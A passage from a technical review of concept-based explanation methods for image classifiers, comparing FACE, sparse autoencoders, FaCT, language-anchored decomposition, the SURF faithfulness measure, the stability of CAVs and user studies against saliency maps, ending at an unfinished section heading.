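NMF treats equally large errors in any two channels the same, but the head may give those channels different weights. Suppose NMF rebuilds a channel as 1.9 instead of 2.0, and the weight of that channel for "police van" is 30. The "police van" score then drops by 3, which could be enough to change the prediction to "ambulance".

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for such changes. If $p$ contains the class probabilities for the original activations and $q$ those for the rebuilt ones, their method minimises

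$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

with $U$ and $V$ non-negative as before. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the predictions matter relative to the activations.

Without the penalty, rebuilt activations can change the network's predictions. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and ran the head on the activations that each method rebuilt. For the class "train", only 40 per cent of the predictions were still correct with CRAFT, and 100 per cent were with FACE. On ImageNet, FACE reduced the divergence from 0.400 to 0.221 for one network, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 for the other.

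The theoretical guarantee is weak at these values. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{KL}}$. For a divergence of 0.22, this is 0.66, so up to a third of the total probability could move from one class to another. The useful value of $\lambda$ also varies greatly between datasets. The experiments use $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and $10^{5}$ for photographs of faces, and on ImageNet too strong a penalty makes the concepts worse.

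For the label "grey hair", CRAFT's main concept was the hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. They may well be right, since older people are more likely to have grey hair, but two sets of concepts can lead to the same predictions for different reasons. Changing the hair colour in the photographs while leaving the faces alone would show whether the network relies on the face. The paper also doesn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

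### Thousands of concepts for all classes

The NMF methods typically extract 25 concepts for one class and then start again for the next. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of concepts for all classes at once, but lets only a few be active at any position. It is a small neural network that computes the concept strengths $u$ from an activation vector $a$ and uses them to rebuild it:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad a \approx uV$$

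ReLU sets negative values to zero. A common version then keeps only the largest strengths, for example the top 16, and sets the rest to zero. The strengths cannot be negative, as in NMF, but unlike in NMF, the concept vectors can contain negative numbers. Sparse autoencoders can therefore handle vision transformer activations that include negative values, which NMF cannot.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders widely on language models and increasingly on vision models. Unlike ACE, sparse autoencoders are not restricted to one class, and because they offer thousands of concepts, a rare pattern such as a scratch is more likely to get its own. But the user then has thousands of unnamed concepts to interpret, and the rebuilt activations are only approximate. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* cites SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models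 in which better scores on standard measures did not always make sparse autoencoders more useful in practice. The paper also mentions a 2026 version that combines sparse autoencoders with MCD's idea of giving each concept several directions.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) deals with the approximation by making it part of the network. Sparse autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts rebuild the activations, and the model sends these to the next layer in place of the originals, so its predictions depend only on the concepts.

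The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no bias terms. A unit in such a layer multiplies its usual output by a power of the cosine between its input and its weights. With weights (1, 0), an input of (3, 4) and a power of 1, the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For any input, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. One can therefore split a class score exactly into contributions from concepts, and a concept's activation exactly into contributions from pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score.

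Removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution, even when the contributions sum exactly to the output. In the example of the B-cos unit, the second input contributes nothing because its weight is zero. But removing it would change the input to (3, 0), which would raise the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The contributions correctly describe one calculation, but a user can't tell from them what would happen if the bus were white.

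They are still a good guide to importance. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, class scores and accuracy fell faster than when the order came from Sobol indices or gradients. At one earlier layer, removing a few concepts ruined accuracy because those concepts contribute to every decision. For the same reason, they do little to explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

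Concepts shared across classes make mistakes easier to examine than ACE's separate lists for each class do. For example, FaCT labelled a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and the concepts that supported both classes included the ball, jerseys and limbs.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure whether a concept looks the same across images by comparing its highlighted regions using DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. They then subtract the score of a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, a large improvement over the 0.09 scored by the individual channels of a B-cos network. However, the score depends on how DINOv2 represents similarity, so if FaCT groups things that DINOv2 separates, the score will be low even if the concept is real.

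FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 per cent lower than that of the original B-cos networks. The larger drawback, which other built-in designs share, is that FaCT cannot be used to explain a network that a manufacturer already has.

### Concepts that come with names

With all the methods so far, a person has to look at the examples and decide what each concept is. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names instead. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), is unrelated to ECLAD's local aggregated descriptors.

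A language model first proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. The method then makes copies of an image, each with a small red circle at a different position on a grid, typically 7 × 7. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, compares each copy with each concept name. The resulting maps serve as the strengths $U$. Ordinary NMF learns both matrices, but this method fixes $U$ and learns only the concept vectors $V$. For a new image, it keeps $V$ and computes the strengths from the network's own activations.

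Akash and colleagues compared the method with ICE, CRAFT and FACE on 500 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-34. The insertion score measures how quickly the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added to a blank activation, and the deletion score measures how quickly it fails as they are removed. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
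| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |

These measures favour methods that put most of the evidence into one or two concepts. At the extreme, a method could return the average activation of the class as its only important concept. Adding this concept would probably restore most predictions and removing it would make them fail, but the user would learn nothing about tyres or logos. The high scores of FACE and the language-based method are therefore good evidence that their top concepts account for the prediction, but not that the methods have separated the evidence into meaningful parts.

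On retinal photographs, the language-based method had the best deletion score, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE. The language-based method's concepts had names such as "bright exudate flecks", whereas ECLAD's clusters had to be matched to medical signs by eye.

When Akash and colleagues had the method learn $U$ as well, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find patterns the classifier uses. The comparison shows that the fixed maps help, but not that the names are right. A stricter test would use names unrelated to the class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for cats. The names would mean little if these worked almost as well as "whiskers".

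Like TCAV, the method cannot find a concept that was not proposed in advance. For the metal castings, the language model's list might well include scratches and pinholes but not an odd shine from the factory's lighting.

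## Do the extracted concepts match what the network computes?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, and nobody can judge this from the examples alone. If a cluster contains forty patches that all show tyres, most people will conclude that the network detects tyres. But the patches could also share something else that influences the network more, such as the shadow under the wheel. The network might also distinguish tyres without using them to recognise police vans.

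Nicolson and colleagues showed that a concept with sensible example images and a high score can still lead to a doubtful conclusion. They trained networks on Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. In one version, only triangles could be red. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the label doesn't depend on colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have needed red. The score was probably high because the CAV for red also pointed partly towards triangles. The network's perfect record doesn't rule out that it used red as one of several signs of a triangle. An analyst who checked the example images for "red" would have found nothing wrong with them.

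### Three kinds of test

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness with the help of a surrogate, a procedure that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. If $E(x)$ is the explanation of image $x$ and $s$ is the surrogate, a completely faithful explanation satisfies

$$s(E(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image. Otherwise, the average difference between the two sides measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Few researchers have measured this directly.

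Most evaluations have deleted or inserted concepts in order of importance, as in the tests of ACE and CRAFT. To delete a concept, ACE covers its pixels in grey, MCD fills the gap with invented image content, HU-MCD masks the region inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero. The advantage of these tests is that they show how the trained network responds when a concept is removed or added.

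Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable because it is hard to remove one concept completely without affecting others, and because the result may be unlike anything the network was trained on. If a grey disc replaces a tyre, the "police van" score may fall because the tyre is missing or because the network wasn't trained on images like this. The second objection is weaker when the concept is deleted just before a linear classifier, because setting its strength to zero changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution, however unusual the remaining activations are.

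Reconstruction tests, such as ICE's and the completeness score, try to recover the prediction from the concept strengths without changing the image. A good result shows that the concepts retain enough information for the prediction, but not that the network uses this information the way the explanation suggests. Neither test uses the importance scores, so these could be completely wrong without affecting the result.

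One way to check a measure of faithfulness is to replace the concepts or their importance scores with random ones. If the measure is good, the explanation's faithfulness score should get worse. (The tests of saliency maps randomised the network instead.) A measure that passes this check is sensitive to whatever was randomised, but it could still rank two plausible explanations in the wrong order.

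### How SURF works

Kumar and Ahuja propose a reconstruction test called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). They set three requirements for such a measure:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores.
- The measure should count errors on all classes, not just the predicted one.

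SURF's surrogate multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{S}_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj} \, u_{kj}$$

Here $u_{kj}$ is the strength of the $j$-th concept for class $k$ in this image, and $\alpha_{kj}$ is its importance. If "tyre" has strength 0.5 and importance 4, and "logo" has strength 1 and importance 3, the score for "police van" is 2 + 3 = 5. The formula is modelled on the last layer of a typical classifier, which computes $w_k \cdot a$, ignoring the bias. This equals the length of $w_k$ times the strength of the activations in the direction of $w_k$.

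SURF compares the surrogate with the network in two ways. The first is the average absolute error of the raw class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two to match. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because raw scores have a different scale in every network and the probabilities depend mostly on the top class.

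### What happens when the explanation is random?

Kumar and Ahuja tested three measures on a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. They began with a "perfect" explanation that has one concept per class. The concept is the direction of the classifier's weight vector for that class, and its importance is the vector's length. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concept vectors as well. The table gives the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

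| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random importance and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's reconstruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's trained mapping | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF gets steadily worse. ICE's test never uses the importance scores, so it doesn't detect when they are random. The trained mapping gives the perfect explanation a very poor result and the random one a good result. With random concepts, the mapping led to the same top class as the network for 97.6 per cent of images, although its raw scores were off by 168 on average.

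That last result supports the earlier suspicion that a trained mapping can recover predictions from meaningless concepts. The failure on the perfect explanation is less informative, because better training might have avoided it. The 101 weight vectors have 2,048 dimensions and are almost certainly linearly independent. If so, a mapping that reproduces every class score exactly exists, but training didn't find it. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) gives a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for the optimiser used. A second version of the mapping, trained with a different loss, had an error of 0.883 in all three settings.

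The check also favours SURF. The perfect explanation consists of the classifier's weights, and SURF's surrogate has the same form as the classifier, so its error on that explanation had to be zero. Still, the comparison shows that explanations with arbitrary importance scores can do well on the older measures. It also shows why agreement on the top class is a poor measure of faithfulness. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate matched the network's top class 97.5 per cent of the time, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

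### Seven methods, three tasks

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts without labels. ConceptSHAP was one of them, but ACE and ECLAD were not. The others were ICE, CRAFT, MCD, HU-MCD, a sparse autoencoder and CDISCO, which finds directions with a singular value decomposition (a factorisation closely related to PCA) and scores them with gradients. Each method supplied five concepts per class. The results for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 were:

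| Method | Error of the class scores | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had almost the same probability error as the completely random explanation. The methods ranked similarly, but not identically, on two other networks. On an InceptionV3, the probability error was 0.226 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.327 for MCD and 0.754 for ConceptSHAP. On a VGG11, every method had an error of at least 0.567.

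In the second task, a MobileNetV2 predicted which attributes a face has. MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6 per cent of the attributes, the sparse autoencoder's on 81.9 and ICE's on 76.1. ConceptSHAP and CDISCO were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the methods could not handle the third task, in which a vision transformer estimated a person's age. The sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

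Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the final layer, including several that had done well on their own tests. One explanation they offer is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, while SURF also evaluates the concepts on images of every other class. The other is that few of the methods are designed to reproduce the class scores. MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them exactly, but only if the orthogonal complement is included, and Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero because a user can't interpret it.

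These are real limitations, but "unfaithful" refers to several different problems here. CRAFT's surrogate usually gets the top class right, but its probabilities are about as far off as random numbers, which suggests that its importance scores are on the wrong scale. For example, if the network gives two classes scores of 10 and 5, the first class has a probability of 0.993. If the surrogate's scores are a tenth as large, at 1 and 0.5, it picks the same class but gives it a probability of 0.622, an error of 0.37. CRAFT's Sobol indices measure shares of variance, and ConceptSHAP's scores measure shares of accuracy. Neither set of scores is meant to add up to a class score when multiplied by concept strengths.

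CRAFT's result for faces supports the same conclusion. Its surrogate agreed with the network on only 19.6 per cent of the attributes, far worse than guessing. CRAFT's concept strengths can't be negative and its importance scores have no sign, so little can lower the surrogate's score for an attribute, and it will tend to predict that the attribute is present. Most faces lack most of the attributes, so this would explain the low agreement.

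However, a user could make the same mistakes as the surrogate. Someone who sees that "tyre" is strong in a photograph and has high importance will naturally conclude that it contributed a lot to the prediction. SURF measures how wrong that reading is, which is useful even if the reading was never endorsed in the method's paper.

The ConceptSHAP result needs more caution. Kumar and Ahuja used another developer's version of the code, which they corrected. They extracted 100 concepts for all classes together and kept the five with the highest scores for each class. The completeness of the 100 concepts doesn't apply to a selection of five, and the paper notes that extracting more concepts would probably have helped.

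Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD in a test that deletes concepts. Measured with SURF, HU-MCD is more faithful only when both methods return few concepts, and MCD overtakes it as the number grows. For ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, extra concepts brought little improvement or made at least one of the errors worse.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where class scores are a linear function of the activations. ACE usually works at an earlier layer and ECLAD combines four layers, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about either method. A good SURF score alone also wouldn't make an explanation useful, since the classifier's own weights get a perfect score.

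### Same concept, different vector

The tests so far use fixed concept vectors, but a concept's vector depends on the images used to find it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", on two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They used the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18, each time. The two CAVs for a concept were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 (a table in the paper gives 0.087). It would have been near 1 if the choice of dataset did not matter. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, so poor training does not explain the difference.

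Two vectors can detect the same concept even if they are almost perpendicular. Suppose a ceiling always raises two channels by the same amount. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both detect every ceiling, although their cosine similarity is 0. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the derivative is 2 along the first vector and −1 along the second. TCAV would therefore show ceilings counting towards the class if the dataset produced the first vector, and against it if the dataset produced the second.

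Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences in other kinds of explanation. They fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. For a hockey arena, the top concepts were a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used the ADE20k dataset, and "plaything" and "road" when they used Pascal. The datasets differ in content, with dogs, for example, appearing in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. They recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD normally do this, because they extract concepts from ordinary images of the classes being explained.

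Ramaswamy and colleagues give another reason to doubt explanations based on named objects. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably doesn't identify the toilet first. However, they measured learnability using the features of a different network, trained on ImageNet, so this is only indirect evidence about the scene classifier.

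A concept's measured influence can also depend on the choice of layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs detected the shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer. The researchers measured how common such conflicts are with a score that is 1 if a concept's influence has the same direction at every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average score over 16 concepts and 6 classes was 0.868, but 14 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower.

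These conflicts arise at least partly because the layers in between are non-linear, so adding the same vector to the activations of two images at one layer generally has different effects on them at the next. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs at different layers can be equivalent for all images only if the function between the layers has a very unusual form, and suggest that such CAVs represent different aspects of the concept. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which can show an analyst that the answer depends on the layer, but not which layer's answer to trust.

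The random comparison images add another source of variation, which Wenkmann and Garreau also found in networks for text and tables. For a given amount of computation on tabular data, the most stable CAV was the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and of the random examples. They recommend this version, with as many random images as possible, when the vector itself matters, for instance for removing a bias from a network. Averaging TCAV scores over many runs removes only the random variation. If "red" and "triangle" are entangled, the averaged score will be very stable but will still measure the mixture of the two.

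ConceptSHAP's vectors and ECLAD's centroids avoid this problem because they do not come from a comparison with random images. They can still depend on the sampled images and on the random starting point of the search. The studies of CAVs did not test for this dependence, and they did not test ACE's clusters.

### Can someone manipulate the vectors?

A CAV is computed from a few dozen example images, so someone who can alter those images can change the explanation without changing the network. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered each pixel of the concept images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to move the images' activations towards those of unrelated images. After this attack, "scaly" seemed much less important to a network's recognition of snakes. When they moved the activations of corgi photographs towards those of honeycomb textures,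 corgis appeared important for the class "honeycomb". Some attacks also worked on networks they had not been designed for. Stripe images altered to attack an InceptionV1 also made stripes seem irrelevant to how a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer recognise zebras.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can also depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily. In an attack on the latent space of a ResNet-18, they manipulated a CAV so that the derivatives for three classes shifted towards signs chosen in advance. The attack is a worst case and doesn't show how often an ordinary choice of images would mislead someone.

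Extraction removes the need for hand-picked concept images, but ACE still trains CAVs against random images. An attacker could also alter the images a method extracts its concepts from. A manufacturer that gets an explanation from its inspection software supplier should therefore repeat the extraction on its own photographs.

### Accurate predictions from random concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns a trained network into one that predicts through named concepts. The developer keeps the encoder and trains a projection that converts its activations into scores for concepts such as "striped" and "red". A new classifier replaces the original head and predicts the class from these scores alone. ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD are instead meant to explain the original network, using concepts that were not named in advance.

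*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a projection as faithful if it detects the intended concepts in the task's images, which is different from matching the original network's computation. The paper shows that high accuracy is little evidence of this kind of faithfulness. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with random projections were nearly as accurate as models with the same number of meaningful concepts.

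This works because random projections can preserve the information in the activations. Suppose the activations always have the form $(z, 2z)$, and a random "concept" has the vector (0.3, −0.5). Its score is $0.3z - z = -0.7z$. Dividing by −0.7 recovers $z$ and so the whole activation, which means a classifier can do as well with this meaningless concept as with the full activations. In general, if the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random projections are almost always enough to recover them exactly. Real activations don't fit this assumption perfectly, but they often vary in far fewer dimensions than the layer has channels.

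Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that converts correct concepts into the correct class. They used the Elements images, where the true concepts are known. The fixed rule can't compensate for bad concept scores. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts detected correctly | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
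|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible in the trained classifier. The random labelling errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training, whereas the detector's errors were systematic. The vectors trained with random errors had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions, even though they detected 98 per cent of the concepts correctly. This confirms that the low similarities found by Ramaswamy and colleagues don't by themselves show that either CAV was bad at detecting its concept.

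The result about random projections applies most directly to ConceptSHAP's completeness score, because the trained mapping can serve the same function as the new classifier in a bottleneck model. This is another reason to compare the score with the score for random directions.

The problem of unfamiliar images affects TCAV when an analyst takes concept examples from another dataset. It may also affect ACE, because its padded patches differ from the photographs the network normally receives. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the risk by training a classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept examples from those of the task's images. The easier the two sets were to distinguish, the more errors the concept projection made on the task's images, with a correlation above 0.9. The check needs no concept labels, so an ACE user could run it to compare patches with whole photographs.

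The findings about automatic labels are relevant to Language-Anchored Decomposition, which relies on CLIP to locate its named concepts. If CLIP consistently marks water when given the word "boat", more images will not correct the vector for "boat". ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD have no automatic labels, so the findings do not apply to them.

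## Do people understand a model better with concepts than with saliency maps?

A faithful explanation is of little use if people misread it. A user study can test whether people see the same pattern in a concept's examples, can predict the network's output on new images, or can find a fault in the network. Only the last two tests can compare concepts with saliency maps, because a saliency map has no set of examples in which to recognise a pattern.

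### Recognising the pattern

Most user studies of concept extraction, including ACE's odd-one-out test, have measured whether people can recognise the concepts. The region-matching study by Grobrügge and colleagues did too. They call their result "prediction accuracy", but participants never had to guess the network's output. Participants matched the region to the right concept 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, well above the results for ACE and MCD. They also considered 67 per cent of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable. If a concept counts only when its description differs from those of the other concepts in the question, the figure is 61 per cent for HU-MCD and about 38 per cent for ACE and MCD.

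The study left out anyone who scored below 20 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and this probably raised all the results a little. The study is good evidence that people can tell HU-MCD's concepts apart, but it had no comparison group that saw saliency maps.

*CRAFT* reports another recognition test, in which participants saw five image crops from one class and tried to pick the one that showed a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time and laypeople 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With sub-concepts, these figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but the experts' improvement could easily be due to chance.

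### Predicting the network's answers

Someone who understands a network's rule should be able to apply it to a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's predictions, and usually an explanation of each prediction, then predicted the network's output for seven new images. The new images came without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer.

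One group saw no explanations at all. A control group saw maps computed from the image alone, without the network, in case any kind of heat map makes people pay more attention. There were three tasks:

- Husky or wolf: the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves people cannot tell apart by shape.
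- Foxes: the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The network misclassified half of the husky and fox images, so a participant who always named the right animal would correctly predict only half of its answers.

Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods. *CRAFT* later applied the same procedure to ACE and to its own method, also called CRAFT. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions for ACE, CRAFT and three of the saliency methods.

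| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT did best on the huskies and wolves, 12 points ahead of Grad-CAM. Its participants saw examples of each concept and a heat map for it. Those who saw only the examples did about as well as people with Grad-CAM, and those with ACE did worse. This suggests that showing people what the network detects is not enough to beat a good saliency map, and that the advantage comes from also showing them where the network detects it.

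On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best saliency methods was only about one point. Colin and colleagues had around 30 participants per group, each of whom made 21 predictions, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of two points. ACE did worse than all six saliency methods on this task.

The saliency results in *CRAFT* are identical to those Colin and colleagues had already published, so the researchers apparently reused them instead of randomly assigning new participants to maps or concepts. Differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the results, though they would have to be large to explain a 12-point gap. Several of the researchers also worked on both the benchmark and CRAFT.

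### Why did nothing help with the foxes?

No explanation improved people's predictions about the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that saliency maps failed because they show which part of an image affects the model's output, but not what in that part matters. They found that maps were indeed less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three tasks that differ in many other ways.

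The concept methods did worse on the foxes than all six saliency methods, even though they were meant to supply the missing "what". People shown ACE's concepts were right slightly less often than chance. The concepts may still have been too vague, since a row of fox ears doesn't show whether their width or outline matters. Or the network's mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. In that case, no explanation of this kind would have worked, and studying one may have distracted people from cues in the images themselves.

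Colin and colleagues also compared the maps' usefulness with their faithfulness, which they measured with a pixel-deletion test. The two were only weakly related, and some of the maps that did best on the deletion test helped people least. A developer who chooses a saliency method by its deletion score may therefore pick one that users find less helpful.

### Finding a fault without a warning

A participant can predict the husky network's answers without concluding that it should not be used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that judgement directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a signal unrelated to breed that the researchers had planted in the training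 images.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on such a signal. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
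|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the faulty network only if they had TCAV and knew what kind of problem to look for. This is the clearest evidence that concepts are better than saliency maps for finding faults, but it applies only to faults that someone already suspects.

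Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That seems right for deciding whether to use the network, although SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. The medians are also rather rough. With a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the sound one.

The researchers also tested the explanations without participants, on networks for dog breeds and for X-rays of hands and knees. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. When they looked specifically for the tag or the stripes, both saliency maps and TCAV detected them. The saliency maps also highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it, but TCAV was less prone to false alarms of this kind. Neither method reliably detected the blur, even when they tested for it directly.

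They then looked at what a user who had never thought of the tag would see. The TCAV scores of ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, were statistically indistinguishable between the sound and the faulty network. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from three of the four saliency methods differed considerably between the two networks. But a hospital has only the network it bought, so it could not make that comparison.

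*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults of this kind. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation, but scoring explanations cannot replace testing whether people notice the fault.

### Would ACE have found the tag?

Concept extraction seems well suited to this problem because the algorithm could propose the tag as a concept even if no one suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues call ACE and the completeness-aware method promising for this reason, but they tested only ACE's first step, segmentation. It isolated the tag in 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

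ACE's rules for removing rare clusters make this result worse than it sounds. Twenty-five per cent of 50 images is 12 or 13. Even if ACE isolated the tag in each of these at all three segment sizes, the cluster would have at most 39 segments, too few to meet any of ACE's conditions for keeping it. ACE would discard the tag unless segments showing the tag with some of its surroundings joined the same cluster. The network's activations might still separate the tag clearly from the bones, so a method that does not segment the image first, such as ECLAD, could do better.

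### Concepts against a grid of sorted images

A user can also look for faults without any explanation method if they sort images by the network's class score. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with automatically discovered concepts. Its images showed two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to the class.

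To check what the network had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. The position of the legs had by far the largest effect, followed by colour, then shape. Changes to the background or posture sometimes altered a prediction, but not in any consistent direction.

Each of the 240 participants saw one kind of explanation and decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The analysis included 192 of the participants.

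| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct about colour | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images sorted by class score | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Counterfactuals (images altered to change the score) | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 19% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the concepts misled people. Four in five thought the background mattered. Many expected the explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. If the legs were important, they expected only the legs and spine to be bright. One participant complained that every image had at least the entire animal highlighted. A highlighted animal could mean that the network uses the animal's colour, shape or posture, because all three occupy the same pixels.

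This is a serious problem for any method that explains by highlighting regions, but the concepts in the study were also weak. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE to a network with negative activations, which ruled out its usual non-negative factorisation. The five concepts they showed correlated with the class score at only 0.21 to 0.34. The images were also designed to make methods that highlight regions fail, including saliency maps, which the study did not test. The result therefore doesn't show that saliency maps would have done better.

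It does show that concept extraction should be compared with an alternative that takes very little work. The manufacturer of the metal castings could sort 50 photographs by the model's score for "defective" and look at those with the highest and lowest scores. If shiny patches were common in one group and rare in the other, an inspector might notice them without concept extraction.

### Can language models replace the participants?

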